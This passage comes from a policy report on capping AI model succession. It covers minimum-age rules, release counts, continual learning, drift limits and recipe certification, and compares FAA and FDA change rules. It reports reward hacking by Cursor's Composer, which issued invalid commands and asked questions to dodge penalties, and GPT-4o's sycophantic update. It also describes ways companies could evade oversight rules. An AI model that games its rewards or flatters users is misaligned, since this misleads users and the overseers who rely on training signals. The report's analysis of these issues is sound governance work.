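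When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the newest model it could have used in its research under a nine-month rule was probably GPT-5, which scores about 11 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The chain of handovers would also slow to at most four models in three years, compared with 78 under Anthropic's 14-day wait.

The AI Futures Project also used its own forecasting model to compare the proposal with a rule that reserved most of a company's compute for outside customers and safety work. Projected progress under the minimum age was faster at lower levels of capability and slower at higher ones. That makes sense, because a company under the minimum age keeps all its compute and loses little from using old research assistants while AI does a small part of the research. The loss grows as AI takes over more of the work. The projection depends on the group's assumptions about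 how much AI will speed up AI research, which nobody can yet check against experience.

The group would prefer a well-run system in which outside assessors limit the risk each company may take, because a minimum age imposes the same lag on a company that can show its models are safe and on one that has just caught a model misbehaving. It also says it has evaluated the minimum age in less depth than its main recommendations.

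The group's own estimates raise a more awkward objection. It puts American companies four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones in raw capability. If only American companies had to follow the rule, their research assistants would be nine months behind the frontier and a Chinese company's would be four to eight months behind, so American developers would have worse research tools despite having better models. The group replies that Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models and using American algorithms, so slower progress in the US would slow them too, and that the US could speed up again if it were about to lose its lead. This is plausible for a temporary rule, but less so if the newest American models go on sale first, because foreign developers could then use them as research assistants while the companies that made them could not.

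The same problem arises within a country, because a start-up or university could rent the newest model for AI research unless the rule applied to everyone. Inspecting every small laboratory would be impractical. A regulator could instead require the companies that sell frontier models to block customers from using new ones for AI research, but the companies would then have to judge which uses counted as AI research.

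### Auditors and exemptions

To enforce the rule, an auditor has to judge from a model's activity whether it is conducting or assisting AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. It wants auditors to have the same kind of access as a company's own employees, which METR has already had at Anthropic. A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, producing far too many sessions for auditors to read by hand. The group suggests that AI systems could help, and notes that a company can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory afterwards so that it cannot carry away trade secrets.

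The auditor's work would be easier if the company kept its research systems separate from its other systems. Inspectors could then check which models had access to the training code, experiment records and research cluster, and would need to read the sessions only in doubtful cases. A new model with none of this access could still give advice in a chat window, but it could not run experiments.

The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring. Without such exemptions, the rule could make models less safe. Engineers often use one model to search for flaws in another, and under a strict rule they would have to search the newest model with a model at least nine months older. Safety researchers also need to experiment on current models, because old ones may not show the same problems.

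Companies could also use each exemption to relabel ordinary research. A team that uses a new model to improve the grading of answers in reinforcement learning could call its work safety research, and it might be partly right. The group proposes dropping the exemptions if they become too complex or too easy to abuse. Another option is to allow safety research only on a reserved share of compute and require companies to publish the results. A company that did capability research there would pay for all of it, and its competitors would also benefit from the results.

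Under a cap on first uses, the exemption for testing is the easiest to abuse. To find out how well a model does AI research, testers have to give it AI research to do. If they give it a real problem from the company's own list and it succeeds, the company gets a solution as well as a test result. A regulator could require testers to use problems that are already solved, or bar the company from using the answers until the model is old enough.

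### Avoiding a count of releases

A company can most easily stay under a cap on releases by holding models back. If it wants the models as research assistants, it loses only revenue, because it can still use them internally. The cap also rewards a company for saving up improvements, as a count of compute or capability jumps does. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, a company making two releases a year would gain about 7 points with each, more than twice the largest step between consecutive record-setting OpenAI releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Reviewers would have more time between releases, but each release would contain more that they had not seen.

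A company could also bundle several models into one launch. The nine OpenAI models that set company records between August 2025 and April 2026 came out on only six dates. A developer under a cap would ask the regulator to count launch dates, because it could then release a coding model, a science model and a general model on the same day and have them count as one. The regulator would do better to count each distinct set of weights once, regardless of how many products use it or when they launch.

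Counting weights would also deal with relabelling, at least in part. An inspector can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that holds a model's weights, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. If Anthropic replaced one checkpoint of Mythos Preview with another, the fingerprint would change even if the name did not. But a trivial correction would change it too, so the regulator would still need the compute and capability measures it hoped to avoid to decide which changes are large enough to count. Frequent rolling updates make that decision harder.

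SB 53's exemption for evaluation would also need tightening. A company could give hundreds of customers an early version, ask them to report faults and call this evaluation. A cap could end the exemption once anyone paid for access or the number of outside users passed a fixed limit. The statute also doesn't define "third party", so a corporate group could argue that a sister company is not one. A single state's cap could also lead a company to launch elsewhere first. New York's Act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws don't reach beyond the state.

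### Avoiding a minimum age

A model's age is hard to measure because the developer decides when training is finished. If age is counted from the end of pretraining, a company can leave a model unused for eight months, give it a month of intensive reinforcement learning, and send it to the research team as a nine-month-old model, even though most of what makes it useful might be only a few weeks old.

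A developer could also avoid the nine-month wait by giving a model that already qualifies another round of training. If a ten-month-old model keeps its original date after more training, the company can put all its progress into old models and never wait. The rule is much harder to evade if any training resets the date. The regulator then doesn't need a threshold for how much change makes a model new, and it can check compliance with the same fingerprints. It records the fingerprint when training ends and confirms nine months later that the research team is running the identical file.

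A strict reset would be very damaging under a cap that counts generations, because every small change would use up part of the allowance. It does much less harm here, because the frozen copy stays eligible and the company can keep using it for research while it trains another copy. The main problem arises when somebody finds a dangerous flaw in the research model, because a repaired version would have to wait nine months. The rule could exempt confirmed repairs, as a compute rule could, and the company could go back to an older model in the meantime.

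An old model can still benefit from newer ones. A company could have its newest model write a detailed guide to designing experiments and give it to the old model, whose fingerprint would not change. The newest model could also generate training data for a successor. Both clearly count as help with AI research under the AI Futures Project's wording, but the output is ordinary text, which is hard to trace once an employee has copied it into a shared document. The work could also move outside the company. In its compute proposals, the group worried that a developer might have another firm generate data with the developer's own model and then buy that data. It suggested that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations. A minimum age rule would need the same commitments.

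Some disputes would arise even if no one tried to evade the rule. An engineer might ask a new model to fix a bug in the research cluster's job scheduler, summarise a paper or draft a funding request for more chips. All of these help research to some degree, and a rule that forbade them all would keep new models away from most of the staff. A narrower rule could forbid only writing or changing training code, designing or running experiments, and producing or grading training data. It would still allow some uses that help research, but auditors could apply it consistently.

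Even that list has a difficult case, because a model produces some of its own training data. It learns from its own attempts in reinforcement learning, and developers sometimes have it criticise its own answers. A literal rule against young models producing training data would forbid both. The regulator would have to let a model contribute to its own training but not to another model's, and a developer could then keep extending one model for years. If the research team used that model throughout, it would always count as too young under the strict reset, and the nine months could not begin until the developer stopped extending it and froze a copy.

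## When a model's weights keep changing

A minimum-age rule works only if the developer freezes a copy of the model. The other definitions also require a fixed file that somebody can test, fingerprint or compare with an older one. At least one company already trains a commercial model on its users' reactions and can deploy new weights several times a day. If frontier developers did the same, whoever enforced a cap would have to decide where one generation ends and the next begins in a process with no natural breaks.

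### Memory, rolling updates and continual learning

When a chatbot remembers a user's name, its model's weights have usually not changed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the company keeps such details in a separate database, and its software adds them to the text the model receives. The weights also stay the same when a model looks up a document, or when it fills its context window (the text it can take in at once), summarises its work so far and carries on from the summary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that memory of this kind will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at writing and using their notes.

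A company can also put the learning in a second model. Devotion AI Labs, a start-up profiled in Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), says its models continuously learn how a customer's organisation works and refine prompts before those prompts reach a frontier model. The frontier model's weights stay fixed while the second model adapts, so a regulator would have to test the two together to see any improvement.

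A rolling update changes the weights, but the product keeps its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024. Engineers often tested many small training changes separately for these updates, then combined them in one model and evaluated it. The update of 25 April 2025 included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

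OpenAI's tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Within three days, the company had rewritten the model's standing instructions and begun restoring the previous weights. This may be a real case of the change in disposition that Pacchiardi and colleagues raised only as a possibility, though OpenAI's post does not include a measure of how much the model changed.

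In continual learning proper, training goes on while the model is in use, so users' behavior changes the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts this with the usual sequence, in which a developer trains a model, freezes it, evaluates it and then deploys it. An evaluation of a frozen model holds until the next update, but a model that keeps learning can drift from its tested state without anyone deciding to update it. In the article's invented example, users of a coding assistant often object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. Training on their satisfaction gradually makes the assistant refuse less. A developer could delete a harmful document from the assistant's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights.

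Composer, Cursor's programming model, comes close to continual learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026. Cursor tests each new checkpoint for regressions and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could deploy as many as 1,752 checkpoints a year, though the weights stay frozen between deployments. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

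### Research at the frontier laboratories

The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. When a neural network's weights are adjusted to fit new material, the changes can overwrite what it learned earlier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model could also lose its safety training this way, because that training is stored in the same weights.

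IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes several remedies for forgetting. Developers can mix old data back into the training, slow down changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills, or add new capacity for each new skill. In Google's Nested Learning, different parts of a network update at different speeds. The fast parts handle the immediate context, while the deep layers stay mostly fixed. Google reported that its prototype, Hope, beat a standard transformer (the usual design for language models) on several language tests. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, said the results do not solve forgetting. He also cautioned that customers trust static weights because a model that worked yesterday should work today.

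Researchers disagree about how soon this will change. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* also argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume, and warns that technical alignment research assumes frozen weights. So far, public evidence from 2026 does not support Douglas's prediction. Pathways AI's August essay *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says that continual learning at that time consisted entirely of feeding text files into the model's context. On 2 December Tech.eu still reported that the reasoning models used by businesses do not learn continuously, though its source, Devotion, has a commercial interest because it sells a remedy.

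Laboratories may also decide that long context windows will make weight updates from deployment unnecessary, a bet Patel described in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If a context window could hold six months of work, a model could learn a job without changing its weights. Patel is sceptical, partly because practice in simulators has limits. A developer can set a thousand agents to work on identical copies of a software project, but cannot send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon. If he is right, the data from real use will become too valuable to leave out of training.

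Developers may not need training to change a model's weights. In November 2026, Zvi noted in *AI #193* that OpenAI's Astra can directly and usefully edit the weights of language models. Such an edit might add almost nothing to a model's training compute.

### What happens to each counting event

Suppose a company pretrains a model, releases it and lets it learn from use for three years. Counting large pretraining runs gives one generation for the whole period, however much the model improves.

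Counting updates by compute works better if the regulator keeps a running total. Suppose a company used 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a dense model with a trillion weights, and now trains it further every five hours on five billion tokens from users. At six operations per weight per token, each cycle takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/2,000 of the original compute. No single cycle comes near the one-third threshold, but the total reaches it after 667 cycles, or about 139 days.

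However, learning from use makes training compute harder to define. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the compute that generates the model's attempts counts as training. Here, the attempts are answers that customers have already received, so a company could argue that the compute that generated them was for serving customers. At two operations per weight per token, counting that compute as training would add 10^22 FLOP to each cycle, and the model would reach the line after about 104 days.

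Each checkpoint scores almost the same as the last, so capability never jumps. Counting every five-hour update as a release would give 1,752 releases a year, while counting product names would give none after the first. The date of a release is also unclear, because two versions can be live at once. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes how providers send randomly selected users to an updated model and compare the results with those of the current one. Under California's SB 53, a company could reasonably say that no single five-hour update is a substantial modification.

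Anthropic's 14-day wait starts when training ends, so it never starts for a model that keeps learning. A company could conclude that it may never use the model to improve later ones, or it could declare training finished at any checkpoint. The strict version of the nine-month rule avoids this ambiguity because only a frozen copy can reach the required age.

### EU rules for systems that keep learning

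The AI Act's provisions for learning systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system modified in this way counts as new and needs another assessment. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after sale, changes to it and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

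CERRE reads the exemption narrowly, so learning has to stay within the limits set in the provider's risk assessment. Providers therefore have to choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broader one takes more work at the start but leaves more room for later changes. Regulators have little experience with this, since the high-risk rules do not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

A succession cap could borrow the idea by having developers describe in advance how a model will change. Changes within the plan would not start a new generation. US medical-device regulation has a similar arrangement. The EU's scheme discourages broad plans because a company selling recruitment software, for example, has to show that the system will meet the Act's requirements throughout the planned changes, which gets harder as the plan gets broader. A cap would have no such restraint, so developers would plan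 for as much change as possible and the regulator would have to set the maximum. CERRE also points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment or intended purpose to serve as a baseline.

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether general-purpose models that learn online could use the same exemption. Before release, the provider would bound how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour and allow for that much change. They knew of no technique for doing this and were sceptical that anyone would develop one soon. In deep learning, the effect of further training depends on data that nobody has seen yet, and there is generally no guarantee that a developer can anticipate that effect. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports this doubt, because the company misjudged how the model would behave even though it had both the new data and the finished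 model.

A plan that works for one system can also cause problems in others that depend on it. In a hypothetical case from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's surgical risk, and a second system uses that estimate to set the threshold for alarms if the patient deteriorates after the operation. When the first provider recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, the alarms may become less reliable, even though the second system hasn't changed. The same could happen at an AI company where one continually learning model grades another's answers. An update to the grader that is too small to count as a new generation could change what the other model learns.

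The objection from Pacchiardi and colleagues applies to promises made in advance. A regulator could still measure how much a model has changed and require the developer to stop the model's learning when the change reaches a fixed limit.

### When an updated system is still the same one

The limit depends on what has to stay the same for a model to count as the same model. Philosophers have long argued about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention the AI version, in which all of a model's parts have changed but it behaves as before. A model like Composer would become a new one every five hours if judged by its weights, so a workable test has to look at what the model does.

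Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, proposes such a test, building on a theory of artefacts by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas. It says that an AI system remains the same between two dates if three things hold:

- It has the same function, meaning the task its designers built it for.
- It has the same trustworthiness profile, the set of commitments that define proper functioning, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability.
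- It has the same trustworthiness level, a single figure for how well it meets those commitments.

Ferrario applies the test to a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak among older patients, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians want a full reassessment. Under the test, the new constraints and explanations change the profile, and the retraining probably reflects a drop in the level. The original system therefore no longer exists, unless the provider had written these changes into its commitments beforehand. Ferrario argues that the AI Act already follows most of this logic, although the Act does not combine the commitments into a single level.

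This test is sensible for a cap that gives people time to review each system. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have counted as a different system from the one before, because OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage flattery, and the rollback would have restored the old system. The test is poor for a cap on capability, because a model could become far better at AI research and still count as the same system if it kept the same commitments equally well. A regulator would also have to allow some tolerance, since it is unrealistic to expect exactly equal levels at two dates. If the level is a single figure, a gain in accuracy can offset a loss of fairness, so the loss may go unnoticed. Ferrario adds that matching function to intended purpose works for most high-risk systems but needs care with large language models, since they have no single task.

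Ferrario also asks when two systems running at the same time count as one, which matters if a company lets copies of its model learn separately. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. A developer with a thousand such copies should not use up a thousand generations if they all stay close to the same frozen original. The regulator could treat them as one generation and test the copies that have moved furthest from the original. A copy that moved past the limit would start a new generation.

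### Ways to divide continuous change

The simplest way to divide continuous training is by date. A developer could save a snapshot of the weights every quarter and count each one as a generation. Snapshots cost little to store, and evaluators would know when to test. But there would be four generations a year however much the model changed. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, the recent rate at the frontier, successive snapshots would differ by about 3.5 points. If progress doubled, they would differ by 7 points, but the count would stay the same. A developer could also delay an update until the day after a snapshot, though the regulator could prevent that by choosing the dates at random.

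Snapshots are more useful for applying a limit on net change. The regulator keeps a frozen baseline and regularly compares the latest snapshot with it, using an index, the distance between capability profiles, or a measure of disposition. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls such a limit a "drift bound" and suggests that crossing it should trigger a new evaluation. Testing a copy outside the product also prevents the model from learning from the test questions, as the live version could.

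With steady progress of 14 points a year, a five-point limit is reached in

5 / 14 × 365 ≈ 130 days.

That makes about 2.8 generations a year. Under a cap of two, a developer starting in January would use up its allowance by mid-September and would have to stop the model from learning, or at least from improving, for the remaining 104 days of the year.

Testing a model too often brings forward the date it appears to cross the limit, because of random error in the scores. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.2 Pro was about four points wide, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.3 points. If a regulator tested the model every day, with an independent error of that size each time, the first score above the limit would typically come after about 75 days, when the model had really gained less than three points. Testing monthly, with a second test to confirm any score above the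 limit, would reduce the problem.

The regulator could instead add up the size of every change, regardless of direction. As with the distances between capability profiles, this total exceeds the net change whenever one update reverses another. When OpenAI rolled back an update and restored the previous GPT-4o, the net change over those few days was zero, but the summed change was twice the size of the update. Successive models can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. In *AI #197*, Zvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse on many forms of usefulness.

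The table shows a model whose monthly updates alternately add two points and remove one.

| Update | Change in score | Net change from baseline | Summed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | +2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | +2 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | −1 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | +2 | 5 | 11 |

The model reaches a five-point limit on summed change at the third update, and on net change at the seventh. A cap on the rise in capability should use net change, since the model is only three points better after the third update. Summing only the gains would not help, because each recovery from a loss would count as progress.

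The case for measuring summed change rather than net change is stronger when the cap is meant to limit handovers. If a company withdrew a faulty update to its research model after a few days, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update, the net change would be zero, but any training data the faulty version had written for its successor would remain.

Summing changes in test scores is impractical when updates are frequent, because the measurement errors add up too. If each score had a random error of a tenth of a point, 1,752 comparisons between consecutive checkpoints would add up to nearly 200 points of apparent change a year, even if the model never changed. Summing distances between weights avoids test error but reveals little about behaviour. If 1,752 updates of equal size moved the weights in unrelated directions, the path would be about 42 times as long as the net distance, because random steps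 partly cancel. Training compute is easier to sum, since the developer can record it for each cycle, and holding the running total to the one-third line already limits summed change. However, the total does not show whether the compute was used well, and it would miss direct edits to the weights.

A freeze period divides training into generations by pausing it. A company might have to hold its weights still for 30 days after every five points of progress, so that evaluators could examine a fixed model. If learning really stopped, each generation would take 160 days instead of 130, and progress would fall from 14 points a year to about 11.4. The company would have good reason to freeze only the public version and keep training a copy. After the 30 days it could replace the reviewed model with the copy, which would have gained another 1.2 points and which nobody outside the company would have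 examined. Freezing the copy too would prevent this, but the company could still store a month of user data and train on it quickly afterwards.

Another possibility is to freeze part of the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating stable components, which carry the safety behaviour, from "plastic" ones that learn in use. A regulator could then count a new generation whenever the developer changed the stable components. Google's Nested Learning makes a similar division between slow and fast layers, but it does not show that safety behaviour would stay in the slow ones. The count would also miss any new capability in the fast layers, which might be most of it. Inspectors might eventually check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals had survived each batch of updates, but the tools for this are not yet mature.

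### Certifying the training recipe

Because a checkpoint may last only a few hours, a regulator might prefer to certify the process that produces it. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* defines a model recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except chance, including the base model, the data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and the rules for which sources of randomness may vary. Under a cap, every checkpoint made with an approved recipe would belong to one generation, and a change of recipe would start another. Inspectors could study the recipe once and return only when it changed.

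The same recipe can produce quite different models, however. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reports 2,124 fine-tuning runs, 59 for each of 36 recipes, on a task where a model has to detect made-up answers. With one recipe, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several did little better than guessing. The researchers propose a "recipe card" that gives the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper bound on the failure rate. If none of 59 runs fails, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 5 per cent. With one failure, the bound rises to nearly 8 per cent.

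These were small models by frontier standards. No company would repeat a large pretraining run 59 times to support a certificate, though it might repeat a short update. If the company made a checkpoint every five hours, even a 5 per cent failure rate would mean about 88 bad ones a year. Testing each checkpoint before deployment would catch many of them, but only failures the tests covered, and OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery in April 2025. A recipe card also records how often a model falls short. The same statistics would work for a cap on capability, with a count of how often a model exceeds the ceiling instead.

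Learning from live use raises a more basic problem, because the data are part of the recipe. A model trained on this morning's users has a different recipe from one trained on last night's, so a strict reading would start a new generation every five hours. The regulator could certify the method of collecting the data instead of the data, but that would not guarantee the results. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* found that a recipe that never failed on one task failed in most runs after the researchers adapted it to a related task.

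Cursor's experience shows how a fixed training method can go wrong as users and the model interact. The company originally discarded examples in which Composer tried to use a tool with an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Under a rule that certifies training recipes, each repair would have changed the recipe, so the rule would need an exemption for repairs, as a compute rule would.

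Certification would also not limit how capable the model became. A company could run the same approved loop for three years, with more users and more chips each year, and remain in its first generation. The certificate would therefore have to limit net change from a frozen baseline. With the model changing by 14 points a year, the company would reach a five-point limit after 130 days, with or without an approved recipe.

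## How aviation, medical devices and power plants define a new product

No government has run a succession cap, so there is no record of how companies behave under one. But US regulators of aircraft, medical devices and power plants have spent decades deciding when a changed product counts as new. In all three industries, new products face a fuller review or stricter standards, so companies have a reason to present them as old ones.

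### Aircraft: a 1960s design amended for fifty years

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirms that it meets the safety rules. A manufacturer that changes the design can usually ask the FAA to amend the old certificate. But section 21.19 of the aviation regulations, the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, requires the company to apply for a new one if the FAA finds the change in "design, power, thrust, or weight" so extensive that it calls for a "substantially complete investigation" of compliance. The FAA calls this a substantial change.

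Smaller changes fall under section 21.101, the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*. The changed parts, and any areas they affect, must normally meet the rules in force when the company applies, while the rest of the aircraft can stay under the old ones. The changed parts can also follow older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", or that the newer rules would add little safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if it alters the general configuration or the principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification.

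The FAA wrote the current test because small changes were adding up. In a 1997 proposal, it described how a manufacturer could amend one certificate repeatedly until the latest model was substantially different from the original. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) noted a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more changes to old ones. Since then, the FAA has had to weigh each change together with all previous relevant changes when it decides whether the change is significant. But Section 21.19, which sets out when an aircraft needs a new certificate, mentions only "the proposed change".

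The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known aircraft to go through this process. The FAA approved it on 8 March 2017 by amending the 737's certificate. The House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), a preliminary report, counted it as the 12th derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

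The House Transportation Committee's final report blamed the 737 Max crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Several Boeing engineers and test pilots had raised concerns about the system. The FAA had found the aircraft compliant, but the investigators called it "demonstratively unsafe" (CBS News, *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*). Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans did not endorse it (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*).

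Classifying the MAX as an amended type doesn't fully explain the crashes, because MCAS was itself a change and Boeing had to show that it met the rules under either label. But the label affected how much had to be examined. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) made explicit that, under an amendment, a company has to show compliance only for the change and the areas it affects. That works only if somebody correctly identifies those areas, and the danger of MCAS came from the way software, sensor and pilots interacted. An AI developer that replaces one component, such as the model that grades another's answers, would face the same problem. A regulator should therefore be able to examine an update closely even if it doesn't count as a new generation.

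Congress responded in December 2020 with a law telling the FAA to reconsider the process, including whether to set a time limit for amending a type certificate. MITRE, a research organisation that studied the idea for the FAA, advised against a time limit and thought the FAA could get a similar result more cheaply by allowing fewer exceptions to the most safety-critical standards. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), by a group of six aviation authorities, agreed and proposed instead that regulators compare each changed aircraft with a fixed baseline, the design as first certified. The manufacturer could move that baseline forward only by showing that a whole later aircraft met all the current rules, with no exceptions.

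Manufacturers have been less keen. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), written by an industry-led committee, called the guidance on the point of comparison "silent, confusing, or conflicting". In practice, companies had compared a proposed aircraft with a recent version. The committee accepted a cumulative comparison for the lower, "significant" test. In its example, a manufacturer adds 9 per cent to an aircraft's maximum weight, updates the cockpit displays and then adds another 10 per cent. The FAA should judge the last step as a 19 per cent increase, even though neither step alone exceeds 10 per cent, the customary threshold for a significant change. But the committee generally opposed a separate, fixed reference point for deciding when an aircraft is new, because it thought this would discourage product development.

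The committee also rejected thresholds based on a single number. Airbus had increased the weight and thrust of its single-aisle aircraft by about 30 per cent, and Cessna those of one business jet by up to 87 per cent, without a near-complete re-examination in either case. The committee proposed five criteria for large aircraft: changes to the main physical configuration, airframe dimensions, systems and principle of propulsion, and a change of more than 45 per cent in thrust or weight. An aircraft that met three would be new.

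This test is lenient. The committee listed 37 examples of large aircraft, at least one of them hypothetical, that did not need a new certificate. Only three of them meet three criteria. One unnamed aircraft meets only two, despite having 109 per cent more thrust than its reference design, 66 per cent more weight and a fuselage 41 per cent longer. Requiring several criteria prevents false alarms, but it also lets a company change one or two measures without limit. An AI developer under such a rule could multiply a model's training compute many times over, as long as the other measures stayed below their thresholds.

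The FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommends raising the threshold for a new certificate again. Existing FAA guidance requires one when "most" of the evidence for the old aircraft no longer applies, and the recommendation would change this to "nearly all". The FAA planned to update the rule by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, but the regulations still had the old wording in mid-2026.

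### Medical devices: a hip implant and its ancestors

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate, but usually does not have to run a clinical trial.

After clearance, the manufacturer must decide whether each later change needs a new 510(k). 21 CFR 807.81 requires one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in the intended use. FDA guidance from 2017 tells manufacturers to compare the changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared, and to consider the cumulative effect of every change since. The same comparison in an AI rate limit would stop a developer from evading the limit by splitting one large update into small ones.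 A manufacturer that decides against a new submission records its reasons in its own files, which the FDA may see only when it inspects the company.

The weakness of FDA clearance is that the baseline moves forward with each new device. The agency compares a device with its predicate, which it may have cleared by comparison with an older device, and so on, and nobody has to compare the newest device with the oldest.

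In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such chain for the ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. The FDA had cleared it without a clinical trial. Its maker, the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, recalled it in August 2010, after data from a joint registry showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Its predicates went back through dozens of devices and more than five decades to early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed.

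Regulators cleared each device in the chain if it was close enough to an earlier one, even if the earlier one had not worked well. An AI rule that compared each model only with the one before it would have the same weakness. The aviation authorities' proposal avoids this weakness because the reference point for comparison changes only after a complete examination.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

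AI software made the 510(k) test awkward, because a manufacturer might want to retrain a device every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, which it first finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

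- A description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. It also covers whether the software will update automatically or staff will do it, and whether every user will get the same version.
- A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The manufacturer has to fix the pass marks for the tests beforehand.
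- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan could include retraining on images from other types of scanner, provided the new version missed no more strokes and raised no more false alarms than the old one. The plan could not cover extending the software to find tumours, because the device has to keep its intended use, and it would not cover an update that failed the agreed tests. The manufacturer applies the ordinary 510(k) test to any change outside the plan, and generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself.

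If a later device uses this one as its predicate, Congress also requires the manufacturer to compare the later device with the version of this one that the FDA cleared before any planned changes. Planned changes therefore cannot become part of the baseline for the next clearance until the FDA has reviewed them.

A succession cap could copy that protection more easily than the plans themselves. Stroke software has one task and a clear measure of success, so the manufacturer can list the changes and set pass marks. That is harder for a general-purpose model, which has no single task. The stroke software could also become far more accurate without counting as a new device. This is good for patients, but the same allowance for AI models would defeat a cap on capability.

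### Power plants: emissions by the hour or by the year

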